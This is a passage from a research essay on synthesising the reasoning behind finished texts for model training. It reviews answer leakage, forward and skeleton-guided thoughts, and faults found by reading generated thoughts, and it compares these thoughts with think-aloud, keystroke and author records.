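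The damage came largely from one line in each thought. In 438 of the answer-visible thoughts, the answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning, and a student trained on these alone scored 64.2%. When Lee and colleagues deleted the line in which each thought first stated the answer, about 1.4% of the text, the score rose to 88.8%. Students trained on answer-visible thoughts also tended to state an answer early in their own work, and they failed to reach any final answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for students trained on forward thoughts.

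Even occasional hints lowered some scores. When Lee and colleagues followed Zelikman's method by showing the answer only for problems the model had failed, the student scored 91.2%, compared with 95.2% without the hinted thoughts. They found a similar drop in programming, but none on MMLU or GPQA-Diamond, where the student only has to pick an option.

The form of the visible text matters too. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted expressions of doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check", in a model's answers to 100 mathematics problems.

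| What the model saw | Words of doubt per response | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 182.5 | 13,054 |
| The problem and a polished solution | 159.8 | 12,036 |
| The problem and a solution with all its working | 8.8 | 1,873 |

Training on 800 correct responses written with information beyond the problem cut the model's score on AIME 2024 from 54.8% to 20.2%, while training on 800 correct responses written from the problem alone lowered it only to 51.0%. Kim, Luo and colleagues argue that doubt is useful because it lets a model notice a mistake, and that the confident responses in the first set relied on information the model being trained would never have.

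The polished solution is the closest case to a finished text, and showing it removed only about an eighth of the doubt. The model was only asked to solve the problem correctly, which fits Lee's finding that a visible answer does less harm when nobody asks the model to justify it. The researchers didn't fine-tune a student on those responses, but they did try another kind of training, in which one copy of a model sees the solution and corrects the attempts of a second copy, the student, token by token. Showing only the polished solution did less harm than showing the working too, but the student still ended up worse at unfamiliar competition problems than it was before training.

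*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, calls the problem leakage, meaning that a student model learns shortcuts in training that aren't available at test time. In one experiment it covers, a weaker model taught by a stronger one scored 59.5 on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, when the teacher could see the final answer, and 63.0 when the teacher saw nothing extra. One remedy in the review is to show the teacher only the first half of the worked reasoning, without the answer.

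### The alternative of reasoning forwards

If seeing the answer causes the trouble, the simplest solution is to hide it. Peng and colleagues compared forward reasoning, written without seeing the answer, with ordinary answer-visible thoughts on 16,000 requests, using Qwen3-Max-Preview as the writer. Forward reasoning led to an ArenaHard score of 45.2 with one attempt per request, and 46.7 when the model made three attempts and kept the one it judged best. Answer-visible thoughts led to 44.0, even though the responses they explained had been through many rounds of improvement.

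Skeletons scored 48.2 with prompting alone and 55.1 with the trained writer. When Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with Kimi2.5 as both writer and judge, prompted skeletons scored 39.6 and the best of three forward attempts scored 39.2. The prompted skeleton's advantage over forward reasoning is small, but the method needs only one skeleton and one thought instead of three full attempts. The larger advantage requires training a writer first.

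In mathematics, *CoTranslator* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained six student models on about 285,000 problems and averaged their scores over six competition-level tests. Skeleton-guided thoughts gave the lowest score for all six. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 27.2% when trained on forward thoughts that had reached the right answer, 21.7% with thoughts written under an instruction to hide the answer, and only 7.7% with skeleton-guided thoughts. Adding a threat to the instruction lowered the 21.7% score to 19.5%.

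Tang and colleagues note that the skeleton method was designed for following instructions. The short length of the thoughts may be another cause. Peng's prompt specifies a paragraph of one or two sentences per step, and the thoughts averaged about 356 tokens. That may be enough to plan a reply to a chatbot user, but the model in Kim and Luo's experiment needed about 13,000 tokens for a competition problem. A student model trained on short summaries of hard mathematics gets little practice at working through the problems.

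Forward reasoning takes a lot of compute on hard problems, because a model may fail many times before it succeeds. CoTranslator is meant to produce similar thoughts with less compute. Tang and colleagues collected about 35,700 pairs, each with an answer-visible thought and a successful forward thought about the same problem. They trained a small model to turn the answer-visible thought into the forward one, without showing it the problem or the answer separately, and then used it to rewrite the answer-visible thoughts for the full set of problems.

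Qwen3-4B-Base scored 27.5% after training on the rewritten thoughts, slightly more than with real forward thoughts. Across the two student models of that size, the method kept 95% of the accuracy of forward reasoning with 36% of the computing. Larger students lost more accuracy, with Qwen3-8B-Base scoring 30.5%, compared with 35.6% for forward thoughts. The answer appeared later in the rewritten thoughts, which also contained fewer shortcuts.

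This works because a program can check which forward attempts succeeded. It can't check attempts at finished prose the same way, because a forward attempt will almost never reproduce the author's exact words. Researchers therefore have to either show the model the text or let it write its own and lose whatever the human author put into the original.

### Whether low anchoring is the right goal

Probabilistic anchoring depends on the probability of the text y given x and the thought z. The perplexity search looks for the thought that maximizes this probability, and Recon's reconstruction score likewise rewards thoughts from which the text can be reconstructed. Peng and colleagues, however, treat a high probability as a fault.

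A score of zero can't be the ideal. "I must remember to buy milk" would score zero on all three measures, because it shares no words with the bridge notice, doesn't depend on it and doesn't help to predict it. Peng and colleagues guard against such irrelevant thoughts by having a judge check that each thought is still aimed at the same request, stance and kind of response. With skeletons, 98.9% of thoughts passed, and with the neutral prompt, 99.6% did. But the check deliberately ignores the details of the response, so a thought could pass it and explain very little.

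Any thought that shaped a text shares information with it, so an author's real thoughts would score well above zero. If Crick wanted to claim priority briefly, knowing this makes his short sentence easier to predict, and reading the sentence makes his wish easier to guess. Thoughts written from the request alone reduced the response's surprisal by only about 0.3%, probably in part because they were leading to other responses.

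A more sensible worry is when information from the finished text appears in the thought. Suppose one thought about n³ + 100 opens with "Let's try n = 890", and another works through the remainder and reaches 890 at the end. Both make the answer easy to predict, so they would have similar probabilistic anchoring, which is measured only on the complete thought. But only the second would teach a student how to find the number. Lee and colleagues' deleted lines suggest that this difference accounts for much of the harm in mathematics.

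Peng and colleagues measured how much incomplete thoughts help predict the response. A quarter of the way through, skeleton thoughts had made the response more predictable by 0.037 bits per token, compared with 0.014 for neutral thoughts. By the end, skeleton thoughts had helped less than neutral ones, at 0.111 compared with 0.141. An early hint may be harmless in a reply to a chatbot user, since a writer often decides what kind of reply to give before working out the details. In a proof, it could be the shortcut that Lee and colleagues found.

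A better goal would be a thought that leads to y by steps someone could have taken without seeing y. BoLT's formula comes closest to this because its prior penalizes openings such as "Let's try n = 890", which a model that doesn't know the answer would be very unlikely to write.

Other methods check only whether the reasoning leads to the right answer. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a model trained to write reasoning from a question and its answer. The researchers keep a thought only if a student model, given the question and the thought, produces the right answer. This removes thoughts that don't help the student reach the answer, but a thought that contains the answer in its first line would pass easily.

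*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) applies the same approach to plans. A model works out the main idea behind a known solution, then learns to propose such ideas from the problem alone. The researchers try to prevent hindsight bias with instructions in the prompt, but concede that ideas found in hindsight may not be suitable targets for a model that has to plan ahead. They also have the model attempt the problem with each idea. This tests whether the idea helps, but not whether anyone could have thought of it without seeing the solution.

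*HEAL* (2026) describes a more direct check. A judge model reads the problem, the answer and the whole thought, and labels the reasoning "Shortcut" if it works backwards from the answer or suddenly introduces the result without deriving it. Such a judge can flag a particular line, which an average over the whole thought can't do.

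## Defects found by reading the thoughts

People can also check a thought line by line against the text it explains. Ishibashi and colleagues print twelve of their 300,000 thoughts in full, six for legal passages and six for scientific or mathematical ones. We can't estimate error rates for the whole set from twelve hand-picked examples, but many of the twelve share the same faults.

### A judge's "Aha!"

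One of the legal passages comes from *Torres Advanced Enterprise Solutions, LLC v. USA* (Sweeney, 2017), which decides which parts of an earlier court opinion to black out before the public could read it. The security company Torres had challenged the award of an embassy guard contract to a rival, G4S, and the earlier opinion contained details of both companies' bids. In the three-sentence passage, Sweeney agrees to remove the details that Torres, G4S and the government all wanted removed. Publishing them would reveal how the two companies compete for such contracts and put them at a disadvantage.

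In the generated thought, the judge considers relying on the protective order, which sets the rules for confidential material in the case. The judge finds this too vague and then thinks of the harm to competition.

| In the thought | Assessment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The information includes proposals and prices | Supported | The passage lists them |
| The basis is "likely a protective order" | Supported, but the doubt is invented | The passage names the order, and Sweeney's own court had issued it |
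| Competitors could undercut the companies' bids | Reasonable background | The passage mentions only a competitive disadvantage |
| Citing the order alone would be "a bit generic" | Invented | The passage contains no rejected argument |
| "Aha!" Disclosure would help competitors | Reason supported, discovery invented | The passage gives the reason but not how Sweeney came to it |
| No exceptions to the order seem to apply | Invented | The passage doesn't mention exceptions, and the judge in the thought doesn't look any up |

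The rest of the ruling makes the "Aha!" very unlikely. Sweeney writes that anyone who wants to keep court records from the public must show competitive harm, and Torres had already argued that competitors would gain an "unfair advantage". So the judge's sudden idea was the legal test, which one of the parties had already raised.

The thought also wrongly starts with a judge who wants to justify redactions. Sweeney started from a strong presumption that court records are public, and refused most of what Torres wanted removed. Gemma2-9B-it, the model that wrote the thought, was given only the three sentences, and this couldn't be inferred from them. But they did show that all three parties agreed, and the thought leaves out this agreement, which may have mattered. In the next paragraph of the ruling, Sweeney notes that G4S had not asked for another redaction, and takes this as a sign that G4S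 didn't consider the material confidential.

### A lemma with the wrong reasons

The algebra lemma concerns three fields, which are number systems that allow addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. F lies inside E, and E lies inside K. An element is algebraic over a field if it is a root of some nonzero polynomial with coefficients in that field. For example, √2 is algebraic over the rational numbers because it solves x² − 2 = 0. The lemma has two parts:

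1. If an element of K is algebraic over F, it is algebraic over E.
2. If every element of K is algebraic over F, every element of K is algebraic over E.

The published proof is a remark that this follows immediately from the definitions. The argument has one step, which is that a polynomial with coefficients in F also has coefficients in E because E contains F.

The definition in the thought is correct and matches the one in the Stacks project, an online reference work on algebra and geometry. But for part 1, the mathematician in the thought argues that the coefficients lie in K, because K contains F, and concludes that the element is algebraic over E. This doesn't follow, because if F and K are both the real numbers and E is the rational numbers, then π is a root of x − π, whose coefficients are in K, but π is not algebraic over E. The lemma rules out this example by assuming that F lies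 inside E, but the mathematician never uses that assumption.

The argument for part 2 has the same gap, since it relies only on E being inside K. The question "Wait, does this really follow from the definitions?" then introduces the only valid argument in the thought. But nothing marks the earlier reasons as wrong, and a model trained on this thought learns to predict them too.

The mathematician's forgetfulness is invented. The mathematician decides to prove "Lemma 9.8.4" and then wonders, "Hmm, what does it say again?", which fits someone who has just opened the book better than someone who is writing it.

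### Faults that recur

Two of the six legal thoughts seem to be written from an advocate's point of view, although the passages are by judges. In one, the writer wants to "convince the court that this toll bridge is a public work", but the passage is explicitly the opinion of the court, delivered by Justice Bradley. The writer also wonders how to prove the point, whereas Bradley expresses surprise that anyone could doubt it. In the other, the passage is an appeal court's ruling on a sofa design, but the thought is that of a lawyer looking for a "strong argument for reversal".

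Other thoughts present information from the finished text as if the writer had just discovered it. In one example, a defendant named Coleman claims that the court has confused him with another man. The writer in the thought decides to check the court's files and reports, "Good, the record shows no other defendant with that name". Gemma had no files to check and took the result from the passage it was explaining.

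A thought about a study of hospital queues combines several of these faults. The researcher finds "some papers", notices that none deals with patients who miss their turn, guesses a formula, and plans to test it on data from a medical centre. According to the study's abstract, however, the formula came from the data. The guess also matches the published formula exactly, including a missing closing bracket, a typing error that even a researcher who guessed the right formula would hardly reproduce.

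The prompt asks for two or three approaches, with some work on each, but none of the twelve thoughts shows the writer working through an approach and finding that it fails. In a thought about how fast two functions grow, the writer considers analysing them directly but drops the idea at once because "there's a more elegant way", which is the approach used in the finished text. Thoughts in which the first serious attempt always works can't teach a model to recover from a bad approach.

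Some thoughts mostly restate the text. One about quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, repeats the passage's points in nearly the same order and ends with the same question. Another is about a calculus exercise that asks where a function is increasing. The page gives only a hint, to find where the derivative is positive. The thought shows that the derivative has two roots but doesn't calculate them, so it never answers the question. (The roots are 5/3 and 3, and the function increases below 5/3 and above 3.) The thought also mentions what "the prompt also asks", which makes no sense as the page author's private thinking.

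The thoughts also make all the writers sound alike, though a nineteenth-century judge, a physicist and a hospital researcher probably did not share the same verbal habits. Eleven of the twelve thoughts open with "OK", all twelve contain "Wait", nine contain "Hmm" and eight contain "Aha". The prompt requires the "OK" and suggests "Wait" and "Hmm", but Gemma added "Aha" on its own.

### What "Hmm" and "Wait" do

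Wang and colleagues ask the model for hesitation words to keep the reasoning from becoming rigid and formulaic. Their prompt for the first draft of a thought lists patterns such as "Wait no" and "Hmm...Alternatively, maybe". The prompt for rewriting a segment lists them again, so each rewrite can add more.

To test the effect of these patterns, they removed them from the prompts, generated the thoughts again and trained another model on the new thoughts. The largest changes were as follows.

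| Test | With hesitation words | Without |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench, literature and arts | 70.6 | 62.0 |
| HelloBench, creative text | 87.5 | 82.8 |
| LongBench-Write | 91.3 | 87.0 |
| WritingBench, education | 73.7 | 70.0 |
| WritingBench, finance and business | 71.8 | 69.6 |

The other four scores fell by about half a point or less, so the words seem to help most with creative writing. However, language models gave the scores, and small differences may be noise.

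One possible reason is that a hesitation can lead to a new idea. In a sample of the trained model's planning for a fantasy story, "Wait, that's a bit too straightforward" comes just before a decision to add twists. A twist can improve a story but is less likely to improve a business report. Removing the patterns from the prompt also removes some of these new ideas, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the words themselves.

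Both sets of thoughts explain the same stories and essays, and only the instructions to the model changed, so the difference between the sets doesn't show that any author hesitated.

The model trained on thoughts written without these patterns also picked up stock phrases from them. It used "first", "next" and "goal is to" heavily, while the other model spread its usage more evenly over phrases such as "let me think", "maybe" and "wait".

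In forward reasoning, models can produce these words without being prompted to, and researchers often treat them as a sign that a model is checking its work. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) describes a search for 17 such expressions in the output of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. "Wait" accounted for about 97% of the matches.

A model can check its work without writing words like "wait" or "hmm". In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) blocked about 30 words in two small reasoning models, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "I". With "wait" blocked, a model still wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding" and reread the problem. The larger model's first-attempt scores rose by about two or three points on three of four tests and fell by 1.7 points on GSM8K. The smaller model's scores fell by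 five points on competition mathematics and three on GSM8K.

Yu and colleagues cut off every response at 4,096 tokens, so some of the gains may have come from shorter reasoning that finished in time. Other research also supports blocking words like "wait", though. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that this shortened the reasoning of a range of models without making them less useful overall. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) focuses on reflections that merely confirm what the model has already written. These tend to begin with a "wait" that the model considered unlikely, and blocking only those cases also shortened the output without hurting performance.

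In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a visible change of mind was also mostly a sign that the model was struggling. The researchers looked for points where a model spontaneously switched strategy partway through a response, and found them in about 6% of responses. On mathematics problems, their smallest model was right in 14% of the responses with a switch and 33% of those without. Harder problems explain only part of the gap, since responses with a switch were still less accurate when the researchers compared responses to the same problem. Reconsidering can still help, since the model's accuracy rose from 32% to 41% when they told it to reconsider and had it try again.

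*Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) gives a more favourable view. It found that a model that used this kind of language was less likely to get stuck repeating itself on complex problems than one that didn't, and that the language was closely tied to expressions of uncertainty.

Words like "Wait" are even weaker evidence in thoughts about finished text, because the prompt asks for them. The text after the word matters more. In the lemma, "Wait" leads to a correct argument, but in the court order it leads to a question that the passage has already answered.

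### Thoughts that go in circles

When Wang and colleagues trained models on the thoughts, some of the models' reasoning became repetitive and degenerate, so they added the two filters described earlier, one for repeated phrases and one for hesitation words in the last tenth of a thought.

The first filter measures how often a thought's three most common n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, occur. If "let me think" appears ten times in a 100-word thought, it takes up 30 of those words, and the filter would probably discard the thought. The second filter is there because a model trained on thoughts that still hesitate near the end may keep reconsidering and never conclude.

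The prompts contribute to this problem. The rewriting prompt instructs the model to use hesitation words "frequently" and also to avoid repetition. The first-draft prompt forbids these words near the end of the thought, but the need for a filter suggests that the model didn't always comply. Wang and colleagues do not report how many thoughts each filter removed, so the rate of looping is unknown.

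Both filters check wording, not whether the reasoning is complete. The thought about the calculus exercise has no "hmm" or "wait" near its end, so it would pass the second filter even though it stops before reaching an answer. A thought that repeats one idea in different words each time could pass the first filter.

### What readers prefer

Researchers have long asked people to rate explanations that models write. In 2022, Wiegreffe and colleagues evaluated explanations by GPT-3, an early large model, for factual accuracy, grammar and new information. Later studies often just asked people which of two responses they preferred.

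In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why people prefer some chatbot responses to others. They used existing human preferences between responses to reasoning questions, 1,367 from one collection and 80 from another. Three language models scored the responses on twelve qualities, and three of the researchers scored a sample by hand. The team then trained a program to predict people's choices from the scores and measured how much each quality contributed to its predictions.

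Two collections and four sets of scores produced eight lists of the five most influential qualities. Correctness appeared in all eight, completeness in seven and plausibility in five. Faithfulness, defined as support from the model's actual computation or the evidence provided, appeared in only one.

People's overall preferences also hid specific faults. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, ranked among the top three but scored poorly for repetition. On the smaller collection, GPT-3.5-Turbo did better than the generally stronger GPT-4 at arithmetic and avoiding self-contradiction. All these models are now old, and they were answering questions rather than writing thoughts about finished text. The people choosing between responses may also have cared more about the answer than the explanation.

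Still, the results suggest a problem for anyone who judges generated thoughts by how good they seem. The thought about the court order is fluent, sensible and fairly complete. A reader with only the three-sentence passage would have little reason to rate it lower, and the invented steps make it sound more like thinking.

Careful reading can show that an argument is invalid, that a thought contradicts its text, or that a formula came from the page. But a thought that contradicts the text may still be true to the author. For example, Bradley may have doubted for a week whether a toll bridge was a public work, then professed surprise in the opinion to make it more persuasive.

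Reading helps even less when the thoughts contain no visible fault. Sweeney may or may not have worried about competitors undercutting bids, and the order doesn't show which. Reading also can't establish whether either of the two thoughts about Watson and Crick's sentence is accurate, and only Crick's later account gives a reason to take the one about priority seriously.

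## Comparing generated thoughts with recorded thinking

An author's thinking is easiest to record when the author is a language model, because a program can save the model's chain of thought.

### When the author is a model

The public OpenThoughts collection contains the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for about 114,000 problems. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could reconstruct that reasoning from the problem and R1's answer, and in some runs also from a short summary of the reasoning. They either prompted Qwen without further training or first trained it on saved reasoning about other problems, written by R1 or a much weaker model.

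The scores measure how much of the wording each reconstruction shares with the real reasoning. *Precision* is the share of the reconstruction's tokens that also appear in the original, *recall* is the share of the original's tokens that also appear in the reconstruction, and the *F1 score* is an average of the two that is low if either is low. The last column is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. R1's real reasoning averaged 6,131 tokens.

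| Qwen's preparation | Summary | Tokens | Shared words (F1) | Shared words in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Yes | 979 | 35.4 | 17.6 |
| Prompt only | No | 1,040 | 37.6 | 18.0 |
| Trained on the weaker model's reasoning | Yes | 4,972 | 52.8 | 24.8 |
| Trained on the weaker model's reasoning | No | 5,434 | 49.0 | 21.7 |
| Trained on R1's reasoning | Yes | 5,767 | 64.4 | 29.2 |
| Trained on R1's reasoning | No | 6,021 | 57.1 | 28.0 |

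(The paper's text gives 58.0 where its table has 64.4.)

The first two rows are closest to the methods described earlier, which also rely on a prompt. The reconstructions in those rows were about a sixth as long as the real reasoning, so even completely accurate ones would have left most of it out. The summary didn't help the prompted model. It helped the trained models a little, and Zhang and colleagues think the scores understate how much it improved the individual steps.

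Overlap scores ignore word order. "Try n = 890, then find the remainder" and "Find the remainder, then try n = 890" contain the same words and would get a perfect F1 score, but only the second could come from someone who didn't know the answer. Two pieces of reasoning about the same problem will also share its numbers, symbols and many common words, whoever wrote them. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much two separate attempts by R1 at the same problem overlap, or how much its reasoning about one problem overlaps with its reasoning about another. A score of 57 would be nearly as good as possible if two attempts at the same problem typically scored 60, but much less impressive if reasoning about unrelated problems scored 45.

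Readers can easily see that R1's own reasoning often backtracks and tries approaches that fail, while the reconstructions typically go straight to the answer. A failed approach usually leaves no trace in an answer, so a model working from the answer has nothing to reconstruct it from.

Zhu and colleagues ran a small test of whether real reasoning is more useful than reconstructed reasoning. GPT-5-mini stood in for the podcast hosts in their data and wrote new reasoning and a new reply for each conversation. Qwen3-8B then predicted GPT-5-mini's replies after seeing examples of earlier ones. The examples included GPT-5-mini's own reasoning in one version of the test and, in the other, thoughts that Qwen had reconstructed from the conversations and replies.

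Examples with the real reasoning led to the closer prediction in 173 of the 307 comparisons that had a winner (56.4%). The paper gives p = 0.015, which appears to be the chance of a result at least this favourable to the real reasoning if the two kinds were equally useful. But GPT-5-mini is a stronger model than Qwen3-8B, so its reasoning may have helped because it was better rather than because it was real. The researchers could have separated these explanations by having GPT-5-mini reconstruct its own reasoning from its replies. They also compared only the predictions, so the result doesn't show how closely the reconstructions matched the real reasoning.

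Neither experiment reveals much about human authors, and Zhu and colleagues say so of their own. A model's saved reasoning is already in words, in a style much like the one other models have learned, while a person's thinking may include images, moods and half-finished phrases. But the experiments do show that reconstruction from a prompt can miss most of the original reasoning, even when that reasoning is ordinary text about a problem with a definite answer.

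### Thinking aloud

Researchers can record people's thinking by asking them to say whatever passes through their minds during a task, without stopping to explain it. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended the use of these recordings, known as *think-aloud protocols*. Because participants speak as their thoughts occur, the recordings avoid the errors people make when they reconstruct their thinking afterwards.

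Some evidence suggests that thinking aloud doesn't change people's thinking much. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), people who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, and people who worked in silence solved 53%. The same problems were hard for both groups. Researchers can also collect many recordings. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) describes 1,346 usable transcripts, with a median length of 326 words, from 236 people recruited online.

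*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compares recordings of this kind with thoughts written by a model. The recordings contain 630 utterances from ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and write the student's next utterance. They gave it either the previous utterance alone or that utterance plus the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

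They then measured how similar in meaning the generated utterances were to the real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated sentences score near 0. The average was 0.16 with the short context and 0.19 with the long one. GPT-4.1's utterances were longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what came before, and the extra context made both differences larger. For example, after a student said just "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 continued with a worked solution to the whole problem. A smaller model, WizardLM-2-7B, showed the same pattern.

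Borchers and colleagues suspect that models write this way because they learned from experts' solutions, which leave out hesitation and misunderstandings. Generated thoughts are supposed to fill this gap in published text, but models may be filling it with more of the same kind of writing they learned from. However, the paper doesn't report how similar two students' utterances were at the same step, and very short remarks may score low on similarity to almost anything. GPT-4.1 was also predicting what came next, not explaining a finished text. A finished text would give the model more information about where the thinking led, but in this experiment more information made the thoughts tidier than the students' own.

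The classic work on writing is by Linda Flower and John Hayes, who recorded writers thinking aloud. Their 1981 theory divides writing into planning, translating ideas into sentences, and reviewing. Writers move back and forth among these activities, so the parts of a finished text needn't appear in the order the author thought of them.

A think-aloud recording still misses thoughts that pass too quickly to mention or never take the form of words. People also tend to pause or break off mid-sentence when a task gets difficult, so the recording may contain the least detail where the thinking matters most. Talking may interfere with writing more than with chemistry, since a writer is already busy choosing words.

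### Keystrokes and pauses

Software can record writing without interrupting the writer. For *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten graduate students in computer science installed a browser extension that logged their edits for four months as they wrote research papers. The logs cover five papers and 61,504 writing actions. The students added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000. The finished papers don't show these deletions, though some will be passages that the students moved or retyped.

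A log sometimes records a thought in words. Before writing a paragraph, one student noted its "main point" in a part of the file that doesn't print. More often, a log shows what changed but not why. In one edit, a writer changes a correlation from 0.78 to 0.68. The writer may have rerun the analysis, corrected a typing error or taken a colleague's advice, and the keystrokes would be the same in each case.

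Le and colleagues had annotators label each action with one of 15 intentions, such as generating ideas, producing text or improving clarity. The annotators agreed fairly well, scoring 0.71 out of 1 on a sample, but their agreement doesn't prove that the writer had that intention. The logs also leave out planning that happened on paper, in other programs or in conversation. For four of the five papers, the extension recorded only one of the three or four authors. If someone had logged Watson's typing in 1953, the log would not have shown why Crick wanted the sentence on copying.

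GPT-5 was poor at predicting the next intention from the text so far. Its weighted F1 score, which counts common intentions more heavily, was 0.41. Always predicting text production, which makes up 57.4% of the actions, would score about 0.42 if the test data had the same mix. BERT and RoBERTa, two much smaller and older models, both reached 0.64 after training on the logs, so they evidently learned something about how these students worked that GPT-5 couldn't infer from the draft.

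In *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) combined a log with the writers' own reports. They considered think-aloud recording but judged it too demanding and intrusive. Sixteen engineers each spent 40 minutes writing a short story in Japanese. Whenever they stopped typing for ten seconds, a panel appeared asking whether they were stuck. If they were, they picked one of six processes from Flower and Hayes's theory, such as generating ideas or revising, and then described the difficulty aloud. Even this distracted one participant, who reported that when the notification rang, "I sometimes lose track of what I was thinking".

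The engineers made 152 reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then tried to identify the process each writer had chosen. It was right 54% of the time when it was given the draft and a summary of the log, and 47% when it was given only the draft.

The paper doesn't give the baseline those figures need. Its other percentages imply that 81 of the 152 reports were of generating ideas, so a program that always gave that answer would be right 53% of the time. By this standard, Claude gained almost nothing from the log, and without the log it did worse than the program. It did recognise some of the rarer processes. On an F1 score that gives all six processes equal weight, Claude got 0.30 with the log and 0.21 without it, while always answering "generating" would get 0.12. But Claude's prompt described the typical signs of each process, which Yoshida and colleagues had worked out from the same 152 reports, so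 even these scores may be too high.

This was the closest thing a short search found to a test of generated thoughts against a human writer's record, but Claude only chose among six labels, and it saw unfinished drafts. The search found no study in which a model wrote out the thinking behind a person's finished text and the result was scored against a record of what the person thought. Yoshida and colleagues' recordings might allow a small test of this kind, because they include the writers' spoken descriptions of what was troubling them.

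### Asking the writer afterwards

The simplest approach is to ask the author, as Crick's readers could do in 1974, but people may not know the causes of what they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

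Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on shared ideas about what usually causes such behaviour. An outside observer with the same ideas would then give much the same explanation. A language model is trained on an enormous number of these explanations, so if its account of a text agrees with the author's later account, both may simply give the conventional reason.

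Later reports can still contain information that no other record has. Crick, for example, remembered a disagreement with Watson, and people are presumably better at remembering events like this than hidden causes.

### Thoughts written before and after the text

Two projects have paid or trained people to write out the thinking behind a text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, announced the Visible Thoughts Project. It was for text adventures, in which a player types actions and a narrator describes what happens. *COIG-Writer* (2025) describes a collection of Chinese articles, stories and other writing in 51 genres.

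| | Visible Thoughts Project | *COIG-Writer* |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the thoughts | The author of the story | University students with eight hours of training |
| When | While writing each step of the story | After someone else has published the text |
| Typical length | 250 words of thoughts for 50 words of story | 1,089 characters of thoughts for 2,214 of text |
| Who approves them | Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, or a delegate | Eight specialists in Chinese literature |
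| Size | 110 stories of about 1,000 steps each (planned) | 1,665 texts |

MIRI wanted thoughts that helped to build the story, and explicitly ruled out explanations of what had happened in it. In its worked example, two students at a school of magic hear a shout. In the narrator's thoughts, a student called Morven has just found a zombie and is about to attack it with fire. The player's roommate recognises Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie. In the story, the roommate only hopes that Morven isn't going to set the school on fire. A model that saw only the story so far might reasonably conclude that Morven is careless, but it couldn't have inferred that there was a zombie.

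The format also had a place for moments when the narrator gets stuck and has to rethink the plot, and reconstructions tend to lack these. But the format doesn't prove that the thoughts came first, because a paid writer could have written the scene and then added suitable thoughts. Only a timestamped log would show the order. Writing five words of thoughts for every word of story may also change how the author thinks.

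MIRI estimated that one full story would take about two months of a skilled author's time, and offered $20,000 for each of the first ten. By January 2022 it had one acceptable partial example, and it closed the project in May 2024. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter*, recalls that MIRI had seen the idea as promising but a long shot, and had hoped the prize money would attract someone able to build an organisation around it.

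Like the models described earlier, the students who worked on *COIG-Writer* started from the finished text. They invented a request that the text might have answered, then wrote what the paper calls a "hypothetical" path from that request to the text, covering the plan, structure, style, cultural references and thoughts about revision. A published article doesn't show its earlier drafts, so the students had to make up the revisions.

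The checks cover whether each step follows from the last and whether the thoughts contradict the text. Reviewers also scored the reasoning for "authenticity", but the procedure doesn't include asking the writers what they had been thinking. All the texts had appeared online since October 2022, so the researchers could probably have reached some of the writers.

A model trained on these examples and 20,000 general ones won 62.75% of comparisons in Chinese against a model trained on the general ones alone. The added examples included good articles as well as thoughts, so this result doesn't isolate the value of the thoughts or show whether they are accurate. Thoughts written by a person are not necessarily closer to the author's actual thinking than thoughts written by a model. The Visible Thoughts Project differs because the person writing the thoughts was also deciding what happened next.

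### A feasible test

Software engineering already has a suitable measure. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked five models for the reasons behind 100 design decisions that programmers had discussed online. It split the models' reasons into separate arguments and compared these with human experts' arguments. All the discussions were newer than the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorised the experts' reasons.

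Depending on the prompting method, the models produced 63% to 72% of the experts' arguments, but only 27% to 28% of the models' arguments matched an expert's. Another 64% to 69% were helpful points the experts hadn't made. This shows that most of the reasons a model lists can be sensible even if the expert didn't give them. However, the models are now old, and what an expert writes for other programmers may not include every reason for a decision.

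The same scoring would work for writers. Suppose 60 people each write the notice about the cracked bridge, using the same folder of documents: the divers' report, a map and some letters from residents. They think aloud as they write, and a program logs their keystrokes. The test would then go as follows:

1. A model sees the folder and one finished notice, and writes the thinking behind it.
2. An editor splits the model's thought and the writer's transcript into separate points, such as "considered closing the bridge completely", and puts them all in plain words so that a "hmm" can't influence the scores.
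3. Two people who don't know where the points came from decide which ones match. This gives precision, recall and an F1 score.
4. They also compare the model's thought with the transcripts of other writers.

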